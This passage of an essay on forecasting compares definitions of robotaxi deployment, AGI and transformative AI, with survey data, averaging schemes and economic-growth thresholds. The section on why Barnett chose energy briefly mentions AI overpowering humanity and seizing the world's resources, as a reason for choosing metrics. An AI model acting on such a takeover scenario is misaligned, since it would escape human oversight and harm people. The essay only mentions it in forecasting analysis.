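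Musk declared victory over Waymo in October, after Tesla's robotaxis had driven more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still driving seven times as much as Tesla nationwide. Whether a company is "ahead in robotaxis" therefore also depends on the area being compared.

Brooks seems to have been too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that it wasn't on a path to a real service, and that the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, was years from any realistic deployment. By December the Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas and was due to start in Miami. He could reply that these fleets are too small to count as a realistic deployment, but he would again be choosing a strict reading that favors him.

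Chinese companies, including Baidu and Pony.ai, also run taxis with nobody at the wheel. These taxis count toward the Manifold market on ten cities worldwide, but not toward Brooks's predictions, which are all about the US.

### What "driverless" leaves out

Waymo's cars have no driver on board, but they can request help from a person at a remote center. Reimer says that this "is not autonomous driving" and prefers to call it highly automated. Others think it matters whether the remote person is helping the car or driving it. The Manifold market *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* rules out remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from afar, but accepts the kind of help that Waymo's cars get. An earlier copy, *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?*, quotes Waymo as saying that its cars resolve most of their requests on their own. Staff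 can move a car remotely only in very limited circumstances, such as from a freeway lane onto the shoulder, at very low speed and over a very short distance.

Good figures on remote help are scarce. Cruise, a Waymo rival that General Motors closed in 2024, admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time. Waymo doesn't publicize its rate, and Brooks reports only a belief that robotaxis in general need help every few miles.

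Even at a rate like that, the car would do most of the driving. Suppose a car asks for help every five miles and each request takes a person 30 seconds. At an average of 15 miles an hour, five miles takes 20 minutes, so the car needs a person 2.5% of the time, and one employee could in theory look after 40 cars. That would cost much less than employing 40 drivers, which is the main commercial reason to build such a car.

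This calculation holds only if the requests are spread out. If all 40 cars request help at once, the last one waits 20 minutes. Something like this happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge of requests caused a backlog that left cars blocking intersections, while human drivers mostly managed. Waymo then changed the software to make its cars more decisive in power cuts.

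Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for physical help, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A car that can't shut its own door is no less autonomous, but a forecaster who expected driverless taxis to need no staff would have underestimated the cost of running them.

"Driverless" seems a fair word for these cars, since nearly all of the time nobody is driving them. Brooks is still right that they do less than level 4 promised. His proposal to track how often people intervene is a good one, because that rate can fall gradually while the answer to "is it driverless?" stays the same. Unfortunately, tracking it would depend on companies publishing the rate.

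### A step toward driving anywhere?

Waymo maps an area in detail in advance, fits its cars with expensive sensors and has people on call to help. A skeptic can say that this is a separate achievement from general driving ability, so we would learn little from ten more cities about when a car will be able to drive anywhere. An optimist can answer that most of driving is the same everywhere, so driving in each mapped city also trains the system for new places.

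New-city launches are the best evidence on this, and they mostly support the optimist's view. Waymo operated in three cities at the start of 2025, five at the end of the year and 13 or 15 areas by November 2026. It probably couldn't have sped up this much if it had to solve driving from scratch in each place. But it had also raised $5.6 billion for expansion, which could have let it map more cities at once even if its cars had not become better at driving in new places.

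A count of cities can also rise without testing the cars much. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, has a question on how many US metropolitan areas Waymo will serve at the end of 2027, and it counts San Jose separately from San Francisco. Waymo spent much of 2025 driving the corridor between them with people at the wheel before it offered driverless rides there. Extending a service to the next town is useful, but it's weaker evidence that the cars can drive anywhere than opening in a city with regular heavy snow would be. As of January 2026, Waymo had made no promises about opening in such a city.

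Data on how safely the cars drive in their first months in a new city would help most. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, the newest of the four cities. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers in the study had about 4.1 reported crashes per million miles, which would mean roughly two in 555,000 miles. One fewer Waymo crash in Austin would therefore have changed the result from 4% higher to something like 50% lower.

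By December 2025 Waymo had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin. At the same average rate, human drivers would have had about 43 crashes over that distance, which is enough for researchers to tell a halved rate from an unchanged one in a new city. They couldn't do that with data from 2024. But the study's lead author, Eric Teoh, warns that the present system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

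The freeway incidents are the skeptic's best evidence. A construction closure makes the existing map wrong, and Waymo's cars kept entering closures for months after the company had tried to fix the problem. This happened in the Bay Area, where Waymo has some of its longest experience. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 blog post, offers an explanation. Developers discover some problems only gradually, because a car has to stay in its lane before they can learn about windblown trash, and it has to drive a great many miles before it encounters fire crews. The post mentions a Cruise car that drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. On this account, mapped service is real progress, but nobody can tell how many steps remain.

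Tesla's experience suggests that maps aren't the only difference between running robotaxis in a limited area and driving anywhere. Tesla relies on cameras and has long presented its system as one that should work on any road, but its robotaxis also operate inside a geofence, a boundary they may not cross. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had 34 cars to cover its area in Houston. If a system designed to drive anywhere still needs a boundary, the hard part is probably making the car reliable enough to drive unsupervised, and a detailed map is only one way to do that.

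The optimist therefore seems right about American cities with mild weather, where the next launch should be easier than the last, but that doesn't support a date for level 5. Metaculus' *When will 5%, 10%, and 20% of the US population have access* (2024) avoids most of the argument because it measures how many people can get a ride and covers both level 4 and level 5 service. Someone who lives in a place without much snow and is deciding whether to give up their car would learn more from it than from any forecast of level 5.

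## Definitions of AGI when abilities are uneven

Driving is a single skill, yet it split into at least five milestones years apart. AGI is supposed to cover most of what people can do with their minds, so many more abilities could arrive at different times. In 2026, people who follow AI closely have variously said that human-level AI is already here, that AI could take over all office work before 2028, and that AGI is about 25 years away. They partly disagree about AI itself, but they also use similar words for different combinations of abilities, and the rule for combining the abilities can move the date of AGI by decades.

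### All of the conditions or any of them

Under a conjunctive definition, a system counts as AGI only when it meets every condition on a list, so the last condition to be met sets the date. Metaculus's two AGI questions, with four tests each, work this way. Under a disjunctive definition, meeting any one condition is enough, so the first one met sets the date. For example, someone might call a system AGI if it could either run a large company or make a major scientific discovery.

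Suppose a definition has four conditions, and AI has a 50% chance of meeting each by the end of 2028. If the conditions are independent, the chances are:

P(all four) = 0.5⁴ = 6.25%

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75%

Two forecasters could therefore agree about every component and still give AGI by 2028 a 6% chance and a 94% chance. If the conditions are perfectly correlated, so that AI meets all four or none, both answers are 50%. In between, suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared cause settles all four together and a 50% chance that they are independent:

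| Relation between the conditions | All four by 2028 | At least one by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| Half and half | 28% | 72% |
| Perfectly correlated | 50% | 50% |

The median forecast date for AGI also depends on whether a definition requires AI to meet all of its conditions or only one. Suppose there are four independent conditions, and the forecast for when AI will meet each one is a bell curve centered on 2040 with a standard deviation of 10 years. The chance that AI has met all four reaches 50% in about 2050, one standard deviation after the center, when the probability for each is about 84% (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). The chance that it has met at least one reaches 50% in about 2030, when the probability for each is only about 16%. With ten conditions, the two medians would be about 2055 and 2025.

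An AI system has an uneven capability profile when it is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find about as hard. Unevenness widens the gap between the two rules because progress on one component is then weaker evidence of progress on the others. It can also give the components different median dates, which separates the rules even if the components' dates are perfectly correlated.

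Correlation often causes problems in AGI forecasts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of necessary steps to get 0.4%. Critics objected that steps such as cheaper AI and more chip production tend to happen together. One of the writers agreed in the comments that the steps are "massively correlated", but said the forecast already accounts for this because each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

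Multiplying the conditional probabilities is correct. If each condition after the first in the example above had an 80% chance once AI had met the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26%. But people may put the later probabilities too low, because it is hard to imagine a world in which several difficult things have already happened. A list of necessary steps can also leave out other routes to the same result.

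### How uneven AI has been

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over a very short time. People find the older skills effortless, so they underestimate how difficult they are.

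The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better results. On another task, designed to be just beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment showed that skilled professionals couldn't easily tell which tasks it would get wrong.

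AI researchers have also had trouble predicting the order in which AI will gain abilities. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists their median dates, which include 2020 for beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, mid-2021 for folding laundry as well as the best humans, and 2066 for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. AI reached the last of these about 40 years early, while robots have only recently become reliable at folding clothes. Researchers also got the order wrong when the survey was repeated in 2022, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected AI to master soonest and the ones it actually mastered. This makes conjunctive definitions of AGI hard to forecast, because the date depends on the last component and experts are poor at guessing which one that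 will be.

The most systematic profile comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten abilities a weight of 10%:

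| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zeros for storage mean neither model could keep learning from experience, for instance by remembering a correction from last week without a reminder. Both also lost points in retrieval for making things up. The mathematics score covers school subjects up to calculus, so full marks don't imply research ability.

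### Will the gaps close?

Optimists can point to the same table, in which GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, vision and hearing, and GPT-5 scored above zero in all three. General models also tend to improve at tasks their developers weren't focusing on. For example, a newer Claude model operated a four-legged robot that its predecessor couldn't.

The average score doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the scores became slightly more uneven in absolute terms. With each ability scored out of 10, their standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1. The scores became more even only relative to the average.

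*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that AI does well on tasks roughly to the extent that they have precise, checkable answers, because developers can train models on tasks they can score. This is a reason to expect abilities to stay uneven, since those that are harder to score fall behind, and benchmarks miss them as well. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* makes a more specific argument, that models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text, and that scaling up won't fix this because the cause isn't a lack of data or computing power.

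Commenters on the first of these posts reply that METR found AI's time horizon growing exponentially in several other domains. That is evidence against progress hitting a wall in any of them, but the growth rates differed, which makes AI's abilities more uneven. If AI can do one-hour tasks in two fields today, and its time horizon doubles every four months in one and every twelve months in the other, then after two years it will be able to do 64-hour tasks in the first field and 4-hour tasks in the second.

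AI can still meet a conjunctive definition of AGI while its abilities are uneven, because the weakest ability only has to reach the required level, however far ahead the others are. The recent record suggests that most specific weaknesses get fixed within a few years, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the last one will be.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, asked about human-level AI in two ways (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the work of every *occupation* better and more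 cheaply than human workers. Both groups had to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore come first or at about the same time. Researchers have put it much later in all three surveys:

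| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. They mention that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after respondents had forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

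That sequence may well explain much of the gap. Each definition is met only when all its components are, so the right way to answer either is to think about the hardest component. Someone who has just named the last job that machines will take over has already done that, while someone who reads "every task" may picture a typical task. If so, the later date is the more careful answer, but not necessarily the more accurate one, because these researchers have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress since 2022.

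The gap also appears in the dates by which researchers saw a 10% chance of each outcome. In 2023, those dates were 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation, only ten years later. The date for full automation has hardly moved since the first survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that survey, put it 20 years away, in 2036.

Researchers' forecasts also change when the same question asks for the answer in a different format, so they can't reflect very firm views. Those who named the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away. Others gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and their answers imply 34 years.

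### The 2026 definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. It ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
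- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This definition is conjunctive because a system must qualify in every occupation, though it can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each. If there were 100 occupations and a system had an independent 99% chance of qualifying in each, it would have a 37% chance of qualifying in all of them. The real chances are surely correlated, but a few unusual occupations could still delay the date by years. A footnote on the institute's page gives a different definition, which refers to top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks and doesn't mention cost.

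The headline median for experts is 2050, but panelists forecast agreement about AGI rather than AGI itself. They forecast whether more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and 2050 is the median year if it happens. Multiplying 80% by the 50% implied by that median gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until around 2057, if it rises steadily between the institute's published figures for 2050 and 2065. For superforecasters, the conditional median was 2047.

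The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts several milestones rather than one. One is an automated coder that could take over all of an AI company's programming. Another is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The most demanding is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Separate milestones suit uneven abilities because AI can be years ahead in programming without anyone having to decide whether that counts as AGI.

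Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they tried several methods to reach that date. Extrapolating the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extrapolating how much faster staff say they work gives mid-2028. Their own model gives February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. All these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

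| Definition | What AI must do | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |
| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 |
| AGI (LEAP) | 90% of non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
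| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures) | Beat the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures) | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

The forecasters disagree about what will happen as well as about how to define AGI. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as hard to build as LEAP's AGI, but Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts' figures imply about 20% for AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues expect that once AI can do AI research, it will fix its remaining weaknesses within months, which amounts to predicting that the last components are highly correlated.

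The experts in the LEAP survey would probably give a date earlier than 2050 if they were asked today. The survey closed before the Navier–Stokes solution, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's study of Anthropic. The experts also expected that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would be one that takes a human 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

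Surveys can use the same term with different meanings. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) among people who took its survey the year before. AI Impacts uses the same abbreviation, but here HLMI means beating humans at every *cognitive* task, so unlike AI Impacts' version, it doesn't require robots. The two surveys also had different respondents. The AI Futures respondents' short-run record doesn't help to choose between early and late dates, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as those who expected it later.

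### Averaging

Averaging is a third way of combining abilities. A strength can then make up for a weakness, which neither of the other rules allows.

Hendrycks and colleagues average their ten scores, but they reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every ability. Averaging still affects how people judge progress toward AGI, and it matters for anyone who writes a forecasting question with a lower threshold. A system with full marks in nine abilities and nothing in the tenth would score 90%. They warn about a system that scores 90% but has a kind of amnesia because it can't store memories, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

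The total score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that rate, it would gain the remaining 43 points by early 2029. But the score for memory storage was zero for both models, so extrapolating it gives no date.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes averages that punish weaknesses. The family of averages he uses is:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

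The s values are the scores for each ability, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. The ordinary average has p = 1. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten abilities means multiplying the scores and taking the tenth root. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak abilities more, and for very negative p only the weakest ability counts. Fourati's preferred score averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

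| Kind of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% |

Practically the same ten scores can therefore put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on how they are averaged. Fourati argues for the stricter averages because human abilities depend on each other and the weakest part often limits a complex system. This is reasonable, but his numbers are fragile. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, and GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaces its zero for memory storage with a millionth of full marks. Replacing it with a hundredth would give about 39%. He also notes that the combined score of 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning test, but two percentages from unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

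A stricter average also makes progress look more sudden. Fourati considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% of full marks for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%.

The weights matter just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of a robot's motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability, which it treats as central to human cognition. The other half goes to the average of the cognitive abilities, and each ability scores 0, 0.5 or 1.

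Suppose AI gets full marks for every cognitive ability in 2028 and for physical skill in 2040, and a forecasting question defines AGI as a score of 80%. If physical skill doesn't count towards the score, AGI arrives in 2028. If it counts for half, a system with full cognitive marks scores 50%, and partial physical skill raises this only to 75%, so AGI arrives in 2040. The 12-year difference comes entirely from the weights. Someone who cares only about knowledge, mathematics, reading and writing could just as well say that GPT-5 had 29 of the 30 available points in 2025 and was nearly AGI.

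### The claim that it has already happened

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four academics at UC San Diego answer yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They assume that people have general intelligence and point out that they have it in different degrees. Since no person is good at everything, they argue, it would be unfair to require that of a machine. They cite the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 and accuse critics who demand more after each success of a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

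The accusation is fair against some critics, but it doesn't apply to a standard fixed in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts having a fixed standard as a strength of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Its ten abilities come from earlier psychology, so nobody can drop the ones a system turns out to lack. GPT-5 fell well short of that standard.

Chen and colleagues could still reasonably reply that a person can have general intelligence while forming almost no new lasting memories. Henry Molaison, a patient who had this problem after brain surgery in 1953, scored above average on an intelligence test, and few people would say that he lacked general intelligence. But he couldn't live independently or hold an ordinary job. Whether a system with his weakness counts as AGI depends on whether the target outcome is a mind with general intelligence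 or a replacement for a worker.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to judging people and language models by their outputs alone. People built language models and know that they work by learning to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, without crediting them with understanding. He would accept that a system is AGI only on evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for its behavior.

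No machine could meet this standard, because a machine's workings always account for its behavior. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would suggest that people had never been intelligent.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) make a better objection to the comparison itself in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*. They argue that human intelligence is mostly social, embodied and collective, so matching one individual is the wrong benchmark. Science, for example, depends on thousands of people who check and build on each other's work. But their argument doesn't obviously favor a later date for AGI, since developers can run many copies of a model and have them work together.

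## Transformative AI defined by ability or by economic effect

Some forecasters focus on how much AI will change the world instead of comparing machines with people. Their usual term is transformative AI, which they define either by ability, meaning what AI could do if people used it, or by effect, meaning what actually happens to the economy. A highly capable system that hardly anyone used could meet an ability definition but not an effect definition.

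### Ability definitions and effect definitions

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. His simple version defines it by effect, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who hear this definition imagine a change that is much too small. He charted six measures of human well-being and power through recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

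Karnofsky thought that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed, disjunctive definition. AI meets it by doing any one of these things:

- performing, at roughly human cost, the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or earn over half of its wages
- being able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- driving the transition directly, for instance through surveillance or autonomous weapons

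Only the condition about jobs is purely about ability. For the others, someone would have to wait and see whether the transition happened.

Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report, which estimated the computing power needed for transformative AI partly by comparison with the human brain, defines such AI by ability, although it expresses the threshold as a rate of economic growth. World growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, and a similar tenfold acceleration today would mean growth of 20% to 30% a year. The definition assumes that people use the software "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it" (quoted in Kokotajlo 2020, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*). A system could therefore qualify even if every government banned it, so nobody could settle a question based on this definition by looking up the growth rate.

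Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures ability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that using AI would be profitable and that organizations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. One of his milestones is AI that could readily automate 20% of these tasks. Workers receive about half of the world's yearly output of $100 trillion, so a fifth of their work is worth about $10 trillion. He admits this is a bit high because many tasks are partly physical.

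Matthew Barnett's definition is about effect. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, transformative AI arrives in the first year in which any of these things happens:

- world output exceeds 130% of its highest previous yearly value
- world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its highest previous yearly value
- fewer than one billion biological humans remain alive

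Comparing each year with the previous peak avoids counting recoveries as explosive growth. If a war cut world output by 30% and output then grew by 35%, it would still be below its old peak. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also uses a 130% threshold for output, and gives roughly even odds that AI will cause widespread automation and growth this fast by the end of the century.

### Why Barnett chose energy

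Barnett included energy in case AI rapidly transformed the world but GDP statistics missed it. He also wrote a Metaculus question about energy alone. A commenter on the Samotsvety team's AGI forecasts liked that question because GDP could collapse if AI overpowered humanity and seized the world's resources, but the machines would still use energy. Barnett's list covers a takeover mainly through its population condition, and a takeover that met this condition might also leave Metaculus with too few administrators to resolve the question.

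A 30% rise in world energy consumption within a year would be strong evidence of a transformation, because energy use is hard to fake and an increase that large, roughly twice what the United States uses, would take something extraordinary. The absence of such a rise would be weaker evidence against a transformation, because AI could cure most diseases and do most office work without using that much more energy, especially if it also made everything else more efficient.

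### What lies between ability and growth

The first obstacle is the supply of computing power. Davidson estimated in 2023 that enough computing power to match a human brain would rent for about $10 an hour, a low wage for a skilled worker. But Barnett calculated the same year that all the world's AI chips could run only about 10 million AI workers of this kind, compared with a human labor force of around 3 billion. The stock of chips has grown a lot since, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. Still, AI could be good enough to do all office work years before there were enough chips to do it.

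People also take time to adopt new technology. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as America's main source of horsepower until 1920. Steam had also been slow, adding 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, then 0.38% a year for another 20. This is awkward for definitions based on economic effect, because the steam engine, the best-known machine of the industrial revolution, would have fallen far short of a threshold of 30% a year. AI should spread faster than steam engines, and Barnett expected a delay of more than a year but not several decades.

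Regulation can keep AI out of whole industries. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the view that governments will stop AI from changing sectors like housing and medicine unless it is powerful enough to upend politics. If so, we could have very strong AI that doesn't make everybody rich.

### A small example of a bottleneck

Suppose one unit of output takes 80 hours of thinking and 20 hours of physical work. AI speeds up the thinking, robots don't improve, and everyone whose job disappears moves to physical work.

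| Speed-up in thinking | Hours per unit | Output of the same workforce |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 times | 20.08 | 4.98 |

Going from a 100-fold to a 1,000-fold speed-up is a huge advance in AI, but it raises output by less than 4%. However capable the AI gets, output can't rise more than fivefold, because each unit still needs 20 hours of physical work. Davidson's growth model has a similar limit. His *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stayed the same.

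A fivefold increase would still be transformative by most people's standards, but whether it meets a threshold of 30% annual growth depends on how long it takes. Spread evenly over five years, it means growth of 38% a year, while over 20 years it means only 8.4%. So the question resolves differently in the two cases, even though the ability is the same.

People who expect explosive growth reply that technology and capital won't stay the same. AI could design better robots, and factories could make more robots and more chips to run more AI. New ideas also help everyone at once, so doubling workers and machines should more than double output. Human populations grow too slowly for this to cause an explosion, but factories can produce AI workers much faster. This is a good argument that the bottleneck in the table is temporary, but it doesn't establish whether removing it would take two years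 or thirty.

### How the statistics treat cheap services

Even if AI makes people much better off, GDP may not show it clearly. If a service makes up 1% of the economy, and AI cuts its price by 90% and people buy ten times as much of it, the extra purchases raise total output by 9% at the old prices but only 0.9% at the new ones. Statisticians can reduce this problem by combining old and new prices, but there isn't a single correct answer. The problem is worse when the price falls to zero. If someone stops paying an accountant and has a free chatbot do their taxes, they get the same service, but measured output falls.

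The steps in an influential estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu help explain why some forecasts of AI's economic effect are tiny. Erdil (2025) works through them in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. In his estimate, Acemoglu takes about 20% of American tasks, weighted by wages, to be exposed to language models. About 23% of those would be profitable to automate, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. AI cuts the cost of these tasks by about 15%, so the same money buys 17.6% more. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a gain of about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's own figure of 0.7% over ten years.

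Erdil objects that this assumes AI will keep doing roughly what it does now. He is right, but the assumed cost saving matters just as much. Even if AI took over every task in the economy, cutting the cost of each by 15% would raise output by less than 18%, or about 1.6% a year for ten years. Explosive growth requires AI that does the work at a small fraction of the current cost.

### Forecasts of scores and revenue

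Epoch AI's review of the 2025 AI Digest survey compares forecasts of ability with forecasts of one economic effect. At the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting fast progress, predicted how AI would stand a year later:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
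| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Forecasters predicted most of the test results well but expected only about half the actual revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19.2 billion.

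Cotra made the same mistake. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she had predicted would be $17 billion. The usual complaint is the opposite, that people in AI overestimate how useful their models will be.

So forecasters' errors about ability and effect don't reliably go in the same direction, and a forecaster who predicts test scores well may predict sales poorly. Forecast revenue is also far smaller than the increase in output that would count as economic transformation. For December 2026, Cotra forecast annualized revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 60% chance of falling between $60 billion and $300 billion. A 30% rise in world output would be about $30 trillion, or roughly 270 times her central figure. Customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, but probably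 not 270 times more.

### Growth after AGI

In October 2026, Metaculus users expected the world economy to be growing by 7.41% a year five years after AGI. Half of the forecast's probability fell between 3.38% and 11.6%, so even the upper end is far below 30%. Only 35 people had made a forecast. They may have had a fairly weak AGI in mind, since a machine could pass all four tests in the general AI question, including assembling the model Ferrari, without being cheap enough to replace many workers.

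That explanation doesn't fit very well with another forecast on the site. A group of 28 users expected only 39.7% of Americans to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in 2025. Together, the two forecasts describe a world in which AI has replaced a third of American workers but growth is only a quarter of what Barnett's definition requires. Growth of 7.41% a year would still be extraordinary, because it would double the world economy in under ten years.

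Energy forecasts show a similar gap. Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year* had a median of August 2082 in December 2024, from 39 forecasters. The median for the general AI question is now November 2030. Differences in who forecast and when can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 50 years. Most of it must come from the difference between a machine that passes tests and an economy whose energy use suddenly rises by 30%.

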